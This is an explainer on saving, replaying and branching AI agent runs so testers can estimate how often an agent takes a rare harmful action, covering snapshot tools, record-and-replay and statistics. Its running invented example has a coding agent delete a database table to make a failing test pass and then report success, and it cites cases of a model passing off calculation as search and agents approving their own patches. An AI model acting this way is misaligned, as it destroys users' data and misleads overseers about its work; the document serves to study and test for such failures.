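# Replaying and branching AI agent runs from a saved state

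## What has to be restored to return to a moment in an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The program, known as the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the task, some standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model replies, and its reply may include tool calls, for example a request to run a test suite. The harness carries out the calls, adds the results to the prompt and queries the model again, until a reply comes back with no tool calls in it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls one pass through this loop a turn. In its documentation a request to fix some failing tests takes four turns: the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. (Usage varies.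 Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer.)

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of replies, tool calls and results. The agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that isolates its work from the rest of the computer.

In an invented example, a shop sets a coding agent to work on its refund service. The sandbox holds the source code and a running database server with a copy of the shop's orders. The refund service also connects to a payment company's test system over the internet. At the end of turn 40, one test still fails because of old rows in one database table. The agent deletes the table at turn 41, and the test passes. The run ends at turn 60, when the agent reports that the refund service works.

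A tester who reads this trajectory will want to go back to the end of turn 40 to find out whether the agent deleted the table by a fluke or would do so one time in three, and whether a line in the instructions would have stopped it. To do this, the tester has to restore the agent and its surroundings to their state at that point and let a new continuation run. This continuation is called a branch, and the 40 turns before it are its prefix.

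### What branching saves

The tester could also rerun the whole task many times, but this gets expensive for rare failures, which matter once enough people use a system. In the extreme case described in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), more than a billion users run agents at once, and even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a million samples will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

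Suppose that 1 run in 50 of the refund task reaches a risky state like the one at the end of turn 40, and that 1 continuation in 50 from there deletes the table. A full run then fails with probability 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

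This comes to about 7,490 full runs with p = 1/2,500, but only about 149 branches from the saved state, where p = 1/50. Each branch also runs for only 20 turns instead of 60, so the total falls from about 449,000 turns to about 3,000.

These figures slightly overstate the advantage of branching because they assume that the tester already has a risky state and knows it is risky. Finding one takes 50 full runs on average, and 149 for a 95% chance. Even with that search included, a tester needs about 300 runs and branches for a roughly 90% chance of seeing the failure, compared with about 5,750 full runs without branching.

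A more serious problem is that "1 in 50" may be an average over risky states that differ a good deal. If half of them lead to a deletion 1 time in 25 and the other half never do, a tester who saved one of the harmless states will run 149 branches and see no deletions. The standard statistical technique, multilevel splitting, therefore starts from many saved states. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) applies it to breakdowns in simulated wireless networks. The method divides the path to failure into stages, saves a checkpoint whenever a simulated run reaches the next stage, and starts new runs from a random selection of those checkpoints. The probability of failure is the product of the stage probabilities. By López's approximate formulas, measuring the 1-in-2,500 rate to within about 10% (one standard error) would take about 250,000 full runs,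 or about 9,800 partial runs at each of two stages.

López also states that the simulator must be able to resume from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. If every branch inherits the same random numbers, the tester may get the same continuation 149 times.

Some evidence of savings with real agents comes from *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which saved the state of coding agents after every turn and restarted failed attempts from the middle. On a benchmark of long programming tasks, this method solved more tasks than four independent attempts did, using 32–52% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Not all of this improvement comes from skipping the prefix, because the agent also saw which tests its earlier attempts had failed and used that to decide where to branch.

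### The parts of the state

Liu and colleagues define the state at a given moment as the environment together with the context that the harness has kept for the model, both taken from the same point in the run. That point has to be between turns. If the model issues three commands in one reply, the environment after the second command matches no context from which the model could continue, because the reply already contains the third. For the refund agent, the point to return to is the boundary after turn 40.

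Restoring the model's side first requires the same configuration of the model and its server: the weights, the version, the settings, and the software and hardware that do the arithmetic. One of the settings is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, but a server can still return different outputs for the same prompt because its arithmetic can vary with the other requests it is handling.

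The token history, which is everything the model has read and written so far, must also be restored. In OpenAI's agent, as Bolin describes it, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt for turn 41 normally contains all forty earlier turns. A log of messages is close to this history but not identical, because the harness sends a structured list and OpenAI's server assembles the actual prompt from it. The list includes encrypted reasoning that the harness must pass back but cannot read.

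Above temperature zero, the sampler's state also has to be restored. The server picks tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, and the generator's internal state determines every later draw.

The harness keeps its own state, including which tools are available, what the agent has permission to do, and how many turns and how much money remain. When a conversation grows too long for the model, harnesses compact it by replacing older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions may be lost. Suppose the shop had written "never delete data" in its first message and compaction dropped the line at turn 30. A tester who rebuilds turn 40 from the full transcript would then give the model an instruction it did not have when it deleted the table.

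The most obvious things to save in the sandbox are the files on the whole disk, since agents install packages and build programs outside the project folder. Some existing tools don't restore all of these files. Forking a session in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, copies the conversation but leaves the files as they are. The rewind command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore both, but Anthropic notes that it does not track files changed by shell commands. If the refund agent deleted the table from the command line, rewinding would not restore it.

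Running processes hold state in memory that isn't in any file. *DeltaBox* (2026) criticises agent frameworks that undo file edits while a process in the sandbox keeps running, because the process's memory then no longer matches the files. For example, if the refund agent's database files are restored while the database server is running, the server's memory still reflects the deletion. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding background processes, so that everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. That works for many programming tasks, but not for one that needs a live database.

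Restoring the sandbox does not restore remote services, which lie outside it. The payment company's test system still has the test refunds that the agent sent it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* that the remote machine on an open connection keeps its own record of sequence numbers and login tokens, which a restored sandbox will no longer match. The clock matters too. If a sandbox is saved on Tuesday and restored on Friday, its login may have expired, or an order may have passed the shop's deadline for refunds.

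Some runs require restoring almost none of this. In Petri, a tool for auditing language models, one model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call, so no real code runs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach on the same target model. Because the conversation is the whole environment, returning to an earlier point only requires removing the messages that came after it.

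### Three aims, and what each of them needs

How much of the state the tester must restore depends on the question.

Exact repetition, the most demanding aim, means getting the same run again, token for token, perhaps with more logging to see what led up to the deletion. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows why this is possible in principle even when the model samples at random. Two copies of a model with the same weights, context and arithmetic compute the same probabilities. If their random generators are also in the same state, they draw the same token, so their contexts still match at the next step, and so on to the end. But fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing, and one different tool result is enough to change the rest of the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model serving one request at a time, with a fixed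 seed, replays exactly. It does not claim this for hosted models, and instead measures how often the replayed action matches the original.

Branching with fresh samples estimates how often an agent takes a given action from a saved state. The tester restores the state after turn 40, lets the model draw new random numbers in each branch, and counts deletions. The server's arithmetic doesn't have to match the original run bit for bit, as long as the model and its settings are the same. Unlike exact repetition, which has to preserve the sampler state, this method needs a different sampler state for each branch.

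Testers can branch a run with one thing changed to find out why the agent acted as it did, or what would help. For example, they add a line forbidding destructive commands, or swap in a newer model, and compare the rate of deletions with the rate in unchanged branches. For the comparison to be useful, everything else has to be alike in the two groups.

| Part of the state | Exact repetition | Fresh samples | One thing changed |
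|---|---|---|---|
| Model and server configuration | Identical, down to the arithmetic | Same model, version and settings | Same, unless the model is the change |
| Token history | Identical | Identical | Identical apart from the change |
| Sampler state | Identical (irrelevant at temperature zero) | New for every branch | New for every branch |
| Harness memory, files, running processes | Identical | Identical | Identical apart from the change |
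| Remote services | Same reply to every later call | Same starting state, separate for each branch | Same starting state, separate for each branch |
| Clocks | Same readings | Close enough that nothing has expired | Close enough, and alike in both groups |

OpenAI has replayed real ChatGPT conversations on a large scale, changing only the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply, to forecast how often it would misbehave. Most forecasts were fairly close to the rates they later observed. The least accurate was for a habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

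The errors could have arisen because the old conversations, which came from an earlier model, were unlike the new model's own, or because the test environment differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes and found that the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A slightly wrong restore can therefore distort the rate that the branches are meant to measure.

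### Three ways back

A tester who knows which parts matter still has to restore them. The harness can reload the conversation from its own records, but the environment is harder. Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways to restore the environment.

Re-execution starts from the clean sandbox and reruns the recorded commands of the prefix. It needs no model calls and no storage beyond the list of commands, but it takes longer the further into the run the tester wants to go. It also assumes that the commands have the same effects the second time. In the refund case, a package may have a new version since yesterday, and the payment company will receive every test refund twice. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which presents a training method for software agents that depends on deterministic replay, screens for inconsistency with three reruns. When some replayed steps were deliberately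 corrupted, performance declined gradually, and averaging over two samples recovered about half a percentage point. Averaging helps with random noise, but the paper cautions that it cannot generally remove a systematic shift. A changed package version would cause such a shift.

The alternative is to take a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox at one moment, and load it when needed. The length of the prefix then no longer matters, though the copies take up storage and time (from well under a second to nearly six minutes for a save and restore, across the mechanisms that Xu and colleagues timed). This works only if someone took the snapshot before the trouble started and it contains everything the continuation will depend on. The second condition is hard to check. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on training agents that operate graphical interfaces, saves the browser's memory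 along with the files and starts several branches from one copy. It compares what the agent sees before and after a restore, but states that this does not prove the two states equivalent or guarantee the same future once outside services are involved.

The last way is to undo each action in reverse order, from turn 60 back to turn 41. This requires a prepared inverse for every action. Xu and colleagues reject it for general use because many actions have no inverse, such as deleting a file, sending something over the network, or anything that depends on the time. Here, the tester most wants to undo the deletion of a table, and the only way to do that is to load a snapshot that someone made beforehand.

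## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

A harness receives all its input as text, including the model's replies and the results of tool calls to the shop's database. If a recorder stored all of that text during the original run, a program can return it to the harness in the same order, and the harness will go through the same 60 turns without a model or a sandbox. This method, called replay from record, restores the model's context and most of the harness's own state, but it cannot supply the result of any action the agent did not take in the original run.

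### Storing the boundaries and running the harness against them

Debuggers for ordinary programs have long used recordings in this way. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) applies the idea to agents by recording at "boundaries", the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. If the code between boundaries is deterministic, a second run can diverge from the first only at a boundary.

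The recorder in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) stores the complete prompt, model settings, tool descriptions, expected response format and reply for each model call. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the result and some data about the execution. It also records each entry's place in the sequence.

To replay the refund run, the tester starts the harness with the same code, settings and task. The harness builds its first prompt and sends it as usual, but the replay program intercepts the request, checks it against the first entry in the record and returns the stored reply. The reply contains a tool call to run the tests, and when the harness makes that call, the replay program returns the stored test output. At turn 41 the stored reply contains the command that deletes the table. The harness issues the command and gets back the stored success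 message, but no table is deleted because the replay has no database.

The model's randomness doesn't affect a replay because the model never runs. Its reply at turn 41 was sampled from many possible replies, but the replay always uses the recorded one. If the harness is in the same state at one boundary as it was in the original run, it sends the same request, receives the same result and so reaches the next boundary in the same state too. This continues to the end of the run.

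Luan and colleagues list three conditions for the argument to hold. The task, code and configuration must be the same at the start, nothing between the boundaries may change on its own, and the record must include every outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. A harness that writes today's date into its instructions breaks the replay at turn 1 unless the recorder captured the date.

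The replay program therefore has to check each request against the record before answering it. Luan and colleagues' program ignores irrelevant formatting and stops at the first request that differs from the record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that also treats a leftover entry as an error, because it means the new run skipped a call.

A full replay requires no model calls. Developers can use it to add logging to the harness, or to test a change in the code that parses replies. But it gives no new information about the model, so the tester cannot use it to learn why the model deleted the table or how often it would do so.

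### Where the record runs out

Suppose the tester replays turns 1 to 40, adds the line "never delete data" to the prompt and has a live model generate turn 41. The new turn is a call to count the old rows in the table. The record contains the result of deleting the table but not of counting its rows, so the replay program has no result to return.

Sending the new command to a real sandbox doesn't solve this, because the replay ran none of the earlier commands. The model's context might include an edit to the refund code at turn 12, but in a fresh sandbox that file is unedited. Luan and colleagues note that a stored success message for a write does not recreate what was written. *AgentRewind* (2026) takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from a log, and restores the environment from a checkpoint made at the same point in the run.

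Without a matching environment, the tester needs a rule for calls that aren't in the record. By default, NovaFabric stops at such a call. The operator can allow some of these calls to run for real, with separate permissions for calls that only read, calls that write and calls with effects outside the system.

A model can also invent the missing result. *Firefly* (2026), a method for producing training data from real web services, returns the stored response when a call exactly matches a recorded one. For a near match, a language model either reuses a stored response or writes a new one based on similar entries. A call unlike anything in the record gets an error. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning test, also simulates missing results, because arguments vary slightly and some calls will inevitably have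 no exact match. It keeps the simulated results out of the main store so that they aren't later mistaken for real ones.

Invented results are a reasonable substitute for a real hotel search, but less so for the refund agent's queries. Whether the agent deletes the table may depend on how many old rows it finds, and a simulator without data from the table would have to invent that number.

A tester can also keep the recorded tool results and change only the model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay in which a new model gets the tool results from an old investigation, and a report compares its conclusions with the original ones at each step. This avoids the problem of missing results, but it cannot show what the new model would have looked up itself.

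A recording also lacks user replies to anything a new agent does differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays coding sessions with a new agent and a simulated user who follows the original user's requests. In one recorded session, the user ran a command that starts a separate agent to review the changes. The new agent had no tool for starting another agent, so the simulated user asked it to do the review itself. In one replay, the agent approved its own patch and the session ended. In another, the agent suggested a further improvement, and the simulated user asked for that too.

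### Running new code against an old failure

The record is more useful when the code around the model changes. For example, the shop might rewrite its database tool to refuse any command that deletes a table. It can test the new tool on the command that the model actually issued, which is in the record, without knowing what the model would do differently.

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle for this kind of test. Developers mark each boundary with a one-line annotation, and Chronicle saves the input and output every time the program passes it. In what they call cut-point replay, the developer picks some boundaries to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the saved outputs for the others. For the refund agent, the stored model reply at turn 41 would go to the new database tool, and the test would check that the tool refused. Because the tool runs live, Chawla and Koul advise pointing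 destructive tools at a sandbox.

The cut-point tests were tried on six small recorded failures, each consisting of a model call, a tool call and another model call. One agent issued a refund whose amount came from the order number, and another deleted a production file. A third misread a request for a trade of about $1,000 as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six cases, the tests failed the original code and passed both harmless edits and a guarded version of the tool written to block the action.

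The comparison test used the recorded result at every boundary, as programmers often do with stand-ins for tools. It failed all three versions of the code in all six cases, because the new tool never ran and the test returned the recorded unsafe result whether or not there was a guard.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the guarded tools, such as changing a comparison sign, to see whether the tests would detect a broken guard. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the comparison test caught none. None of the 141 alterations that the cut-point tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed details such as a status label, but the guard still blocked the action. However, each recording tests only one input, so a guard that stops the refund agent's exact command might miss a command that empties the table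 without deleting it.

Chronicle's full replay also gave identical results in 20 repetitions, with no model calls. The six agents used a deterministic program in place of a model, so this shows that the replay machinery works but doesn't test recordings of a real model's output. The evidence is also weaker because the same authors created the failures, guards and tests.

Chronicle guards against a stale record by counting how many times the program reaches each named boundary. The third time the program reaches a boundary with a given name, it gets the third stored result for that name. The replay stops with an error if the program reaches a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before. This check doesn't detect changes of order, so if new code swaps two database queries recorded under the same name, each query receives the other's result and the replay continues. Chawla and Koul suggest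 adding a check on the order. Comparing the full request, as Luan and colleagues do, would also detect the swap.

### Replaying the prefix and letting the model continue

To learn about the model itself, the tester has to let it run live after the prefix. Luan and colleagues measured how much a replayed prefix helps with this. They ran 200 web tasks once on each of three systems in which several agents work together, and kept the 536 runs that failed. Each run became a bundle

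S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩,

where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration and R the stored model and tool calls. G is a graph of which events depended on which others, and O is the order in which they happened. The order needs its own entry because agents can work in parallel, so the same dependencies may allow several orders.

Human annotators had marked the step where each failed run went wrong. Luan and colleagues compared rerunning the whole task with replaying everything before that step from the record and running the rest live, using the same model at temperature zero for both. Complete reruns failed in the same way 68% of the time, and replays did so 81% of the time. All three attempts to reproduce a failure succeeded in 41% of cases with reruns and 52% with replays.

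Every replayed prefix matched the original exactly, so a good part of the remaining variation arose after the prefix. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected the replay's request with an error code for too many requests. The benefit was greater for longer prefixes. It was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded steps (71% of cases) and about 26 points when it reused nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgments confirmed five errors, and in each one the model had missed a real reproduction.

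A successful rerun is poor evidence that a fix worked. In the same study, Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. They also reran the 536 failures from the start, up to three times each and without guidance, and 37 (6.9%) succeeded. In one of these successes, the task was to find how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The agents never found the weather records but guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted it. So if a tester adds a line to the refund agent's instructions, reruns the task from the start and sees the table survive, they cannot conclude that the new line saved it.

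Intervening at one chosen step worked better. When rules and a judging model flagged a suspicious step, the system replayed the run up to that step and continued with advice based on the symptom. This repaired 108 failures (20.1%) with one attempt each. Intervening at a random step without advice repaired only 3.7%, so replay alone does not explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the choice of step and how much from the advice.

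Some of these continuations may have started from the wrong environment. In 70 of the 200 tasks, the agents had to change data on a website, and Luan and colleagues did not exclude failures whose continuation depended on an earlier change. They say their replay guarantee does not cover any variation from this source.

### A log for a sandbox that is still running

If the original sandbox has survived, the log and the environment can be made consistent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on this when training its models on agent tasks. Its scheduler could interrupt any training job to free the GPUs. The agent loop ran inside the training job and stopped with it, but the sandbox kept running on other machines.

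DeepSeek's sandbox platform, DSec, therefore kept an ordered log of every command and its result, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. When the job resumed, the training software restored its own saved state and issued its next commands. If the sandbox had already completed one of them, DSec returned the stored result without running it again. Suppose an interruption hits the refund agent just after it has sent a test refund. Running the command again would send a second one. With the log, the agent gets the stored confirmation, and the first command that has no stored result runs for real, in a sandbox that already contains the effects of everything before it. (Crab, a checkpointing system for agents, also fast-forwards from cached responses.)

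This works for continuing a run but not for returning to an earlier turn. By turn 60 the table is gone from the surviving sandbox, and the stored results will not restore the sandbox to its state at turn 40.

DeepSeek has since found a simpler way to handle interruptions. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model, the agent loop runs on the same platform as the sandbox, outside the pool of machines that the scheduler can interrupt. The loop and the sandbox together keep the complete state, so a resumed job reconnects without replaying the log.

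### Live data, frozen responses and what counts as the same

When the tools run again, the tester has to choose between current data and the old data. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that the two options test different things. Rerunning the refund agent against today's payment system shows what it would do now, but a change in its behaviour could come from the model or from the payment system. Reusing the saved responses rules out changes in the payment system, so a difference must come from the agent's side, but it doesn't show whether the agent can handle the system as it is today.

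The tester must also decide what has to match between runs. Khatchadourian's test harness for financial agents, DFAH, compares the final decision, the set of tools used and the order of the tool calls. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data-quality problems three times each. All three runs agreed on the decision in 84% of cases, on the set of tools in 56% and on the order of calls in 26%. In a case involving a negative trade price, the model chose to quarantine the record every time, but only one run also called the tool for escalating to a human. Similarly, the refund agent could report success in every branch but delete the table in only some of them.

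An agent can also call the same tools on each run and still reach different decisions. On a set of 50 compliance alerts, the open model GPT-OSS 20B called tools in the same order in 92% of cases but reached the same decision in only 86%. These figures depend on how many times each case is run. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match 73% of the time, but eight runs will all match only 43% of the time.

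Newer models show the same gap. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 and measured the share of repeats that matched the most common result for each case. It was 94–95% for decisions and 67–69% for the order of tools, but only 45–52% when the arguments and results had to match as well. Some of the extra differences are just wording. Others matter more: in one case, all three runs called the same tools in the same order, but one searched with a slightly different term and missed a record of 50 similar cases that the other two found. (The action-match rate, another measure of agreement, compares single actions.)

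### What to log at run time

Some gaps in a record can be filled afterwards. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) rebuilt the input files from agents' logs and repeated 11,007 simulator calls. Of the 5,009 outputs checked against the originals, 4,971 were identical and the rest differed only in line order. This worked because the same simulator and database were still available and the simulator was deterministic. Replies from models and responses from remote services usually can't be recovered this way, so the recorder has to capture them while the agent runs.

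- The exact request to the model, with all messages, tool descriptions and settings as sent, and the model version that the server reports. Khatchadourian's older logs gave a temperature of zero for Claude runs whose requests had left the temperature out.
- The raw reply, before any parsing. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), malformed output from an open model sometimes reached the agent as an apparently normal tool call with no arguments. Without the raw text, nobody can tell whether the model or the parser made the mistake.
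- The parser's interpretation, including any default it used. Khatchadourian's program filled in a standard decision when it couldn't read the model's answer, and the logs did not mark these cases.
- The token IDs, which are the numbers that stand for the tokens, for both prompt and reply. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that identical text can split into different tokens the second time, and its server software returns the IDs on request. LMSYS (2026) warns that rebuilding a prompt from saved messages can also change the tokens. Microsoft notes that OpenAI's public API doesn't provide the IDs, so a log of those models has to make do with text.
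- The random seed, where the server accepts one, and the state of any simulated user. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves both before each user turn, along with the conversation and the state of the agent and its tools.
- Every tool call's name, arguments, complete result, errors and timing. A hash (a short fingerprint of the data) can reveal that a result has changed, but NovaFabric cannot replay a result that it stored only in that form.
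- The order of events, with parallel calls and retries as separate entries. Otherwise a successful retry can hide the failure before it.
- A second list of tool calls, made by the program that executes them. When Khatchadourian deleted the first call from each of 48 recorded runs, the repeats still agreed perfectly with one another. A check for required tools noticed 24 of the deletions, and a comparison with the second list caught all 48.
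- The harness's code version, permissions and remaining budget, the summary from each compaction, and every clock reading or random number that the harness uses.
- The sandbox's starting image, and the name of the snapshot that belongs to each turn, if there is one.
- A note of what the recorder removed for privacy. The refund agent's prompts may contain customers' orders, and Chawla and Koul remove secrets before they store anything. NovaFabric's automatic scanner can miss passwords and personal data, so someone still has to decide who may read the log.

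## Saving files and running processes together

Along with the logged conversation, the tester needs a sandbox from the end of turn 40 that has the agent's code edits, a running database server, and a table that still exists. Many snapshots save only part of this, and the next command may depend on the part they leave out.

### What each kind of snapshot captures

Some agent frameworks save only the chat history and a note of how far the task has got. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planarian* that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update.

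A program can also save the project's files by committing the project folder to a separate git repository at every step. This records edits made by shell commands as well as by the file editor. It does not save packages and data elsewhere on the disk, or any running processes.

Committing a container image saves the container's file system, including installed packages. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that to branch this way, the harness has to stop the container, commit it and launch a new one, which discards everything in memory. This would shut down the refund agent's database server and anything else the agent had left running in the terminal. For this reason, *Waypoint* (DAPLab, 2026), a checkpointing tool from Columbia University, also saves shell settings, background jobs and activated programming environments.

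A process dump saves the running programs and their memory but not the files on disk. The usual Linux tool for this is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace).

A virtual machine snapshot saves the memory and disk of a whole simulated computer. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, give the cloud service E2B as an example, but *TimeTravelContainer* lists E2B's snapshots as covering only files, so testers should check what their own service saves. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of security failures after rollback, notes that even a virtual machine snapshot may not include the framework's records if they are stored outside the machine.

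| Snapshot | Captures | Misses | Refund agent after returning from turn 60 to turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Conversation, task progress | Files, processes | Context from turn 40, sandbox from turn 60 |
| Git copy of the workspace | Project files | Rest of the disk, processes | Right code, but the table is still gone if its data lies outside the project |
| Container image commit | The container's file system | Processes, memory, shell settings | Right files, database server off |
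| CRIU dump alone | Processes and their memory | Most file contents | Server from turn 40, disk from turn 60 |
| CRIU dump with a file snapshot | Both, if they come from the same moment | Anything outside the container | Server and table as they were |
| Virtual machine | Disk, memory, processes, operating system | Anything outside the machine | Server and table as they were |

### How CRIU copies a running process

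CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* describes how CRIU saves a process together with its threads and descendants. CRIU finds them all, freezes them, and reads their open files, pipes and memory layout from a directory where Linux publishes this information. The contents of memory are only accessible from inside a process, so CRIU inserts a small piece of its own code into each frozen process, runs it to copy the memory out, and then removes it.

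To restore, CRIU creates a new family of processes with the same structure and reopens their files. Each new process then swaps its own memory for the saved memory and continues from where the original stopped. CRIU restores the timers in the last stage so that they don't go off too early.

The dump still depends on the disk. CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* explains that the dump leaves out any page of memory that holds an unchanged copy of part of a file. The restored process will get that page from whatever file is on disk at the time.

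Connections to anything outside the group of processes being saved are harder to save. By default, CRIU only dumps a group that has no such connections, and CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* also lists file locks and hardware devices as obstacles. Even a program started from a shell has an outside connection, because it belongs to the shell's session and uses its terminal. Dumping the whole container is therefore easier than picking out the database server, but the refund service's connection to the payment company still leads outside the container. The training system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* closes such connections during a restore so that each branch can open its own.

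### Combining parts from different moments

CRIU normally kills the processes after dumping them. It can leave them running, but its manual calls this "pretty dangerous" because they may then delete files that the dump needs. The manual advises at least taking a file system snapshot at the same time. A tester has to use the leave-running option, or something like it, because the run must continue past turn 40 and nobody yet knows that turn 41 will go wrong.

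If the tester restores the database server from turn 40 onto the disk from turn 60, the server's memory still lists the table, but the table's files are gone. A query might fail, succeed if the rows it needs are in memory, or cause the server to write old data over newer files. Guo, Chen and colleagues warn that parts captured separately, as here, can describe "an environment that never existed".

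CRIU checks that each open file has not changed since the dump. In one mode it compares only the file's size, so it would miss a change that leaves the size the same.

Restoring files without processes can also fail without any warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried it on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. They copied saved database files back into place, but the program was using a copy of the database in memory and ignored the restored files. There was no error message. (AppWorld has its own save and load functions, which they did not test. The problem arises for people who build their own snapshots.)

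The harness's notes can also stop matching the files. In an example from *Safe to Resume?*, an agent checks a deployment file, and its framework records that the file is valid. The sandbox then crashes. The framework restores its record, but the workspace comes back from the original template, so the agent may deploy an unchecked file.

To avoid these mismatches, Planarian waits for running commands to finish, freezes all the container's processes, and makes a CRIU dump and a file system snapshot before letting the processes continue. If any part fails, it does not offer the result as a restore point. When it restores, it puts the files back before it starts the processes.

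### Fifty tasks with one crash each

Wu and colleagues measured how much it matters when a recovery leaves out files or processes. They used 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had solved in an undisturbed run. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line jobs such as compiling programs and setting up servers. They then crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each task and tried three ways of recovering: restarting the task from the beginning, restoring only the chat history, and restoring the chat history and files but no processes.

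The experiment had two versions. In trace replay, the agent issued the commands from the original run, whatever state the sandbox was in. In the other version, a live model read each result and chose the next command.

| Recovery method | Solved with trace replay | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |
| Chat history only | 6% | 28% |
| Chat history and files | 48% | 34% |

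Restarting always worked, but it made the median solving time 1.81 times as long with trace replay and 1.55 times as long with the live model.

When only the chat history survived, the live model solved 14 of the 50 tasks, while replay solved 3. Unlike a recorded command, a live model can respond to an error message by recreating the missing file or reinstalling the missing package.

When the files survived as well, the live model did worse than the recording, solving 17 tasks instead of 24. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model detects something missing and tries to fix it, and that its fixes move the sandbox further from the original run. In the refund example, the model might find the database server off and restart it, which would be harmless. Or it might treat the installation as broken and set up a new, empty database, so that the remaining steps no longer make sense.

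The evidence for repair is stronger than the evidence for disturbance. Assuming the two sets of runs were independent, the rise from 3 tasks to 14 is about three standard errors, but the fall from 24 to 17 is about one and a half, so chance could explain the fall. Ordinary variation in the model's answers probably doesn't explain the failures as a whole, since the same live model solved all 50 tasks after a restart.

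Both effects are bad for a tester. If the refund agent sets up a new database, no old rows will make the test fail, so the agent will have no reason to delete the table. The branch will look like a success for the agent even though the restore failed. Even after a perfect repair, the context will contain turns and error messages that the original agent never saw.

A model may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents work that an earlier agent had declared finished although hidden tests still failed. On DeepSWE, one of its two benchmarks, between 59% and 88% of each agent's unsuccessful attempts ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. Unlike a restored agent, these agents had no chat history from the earlier attempt, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the model to detect a bad restore.

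Wu and colleagues then ran a larger evaluation on three combinations of agent and benchmark, with 100 solved tasks each. They again crashed every task once at a random point. This time they tested only trace replay and Crab, their own system, which saves files and processes when either has changed.

| Agent and benchmark | Chat history only | Chat history and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
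| iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent on SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in existing software and grades the final change to the code. Its tasks rarely leave a program running from one turn to the next, so restoring the files was enough. Terminal-Bench grades the whole sandbox, and many of its tasks depend on background processes.

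Restarting from scratch also recovered all the tasks, as did saving everything after every turn. The 100% figures mean that the remaining recorded commands still led to a passing result. Wu and colleagues did not compare the whole restored state with the original, so they would have missed any difference that did not affect the graded results.

### How Crab decides what to save

Crab works without changes to the agent. It runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and monitors the traffic between the agent and the model through a proxy, a program that passes on their messages. A new request to the model means the agent has finished the tool calls from the previous reply, so the proxy treats the request as the end of a turn.

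The proxy forwards the request straight away, and Crab makes the snapshot while the model is working. If the reply arrives before the snapshot is complete, the proxy holds it back so that the agent can't change the sandbox while Crab is still copying it.

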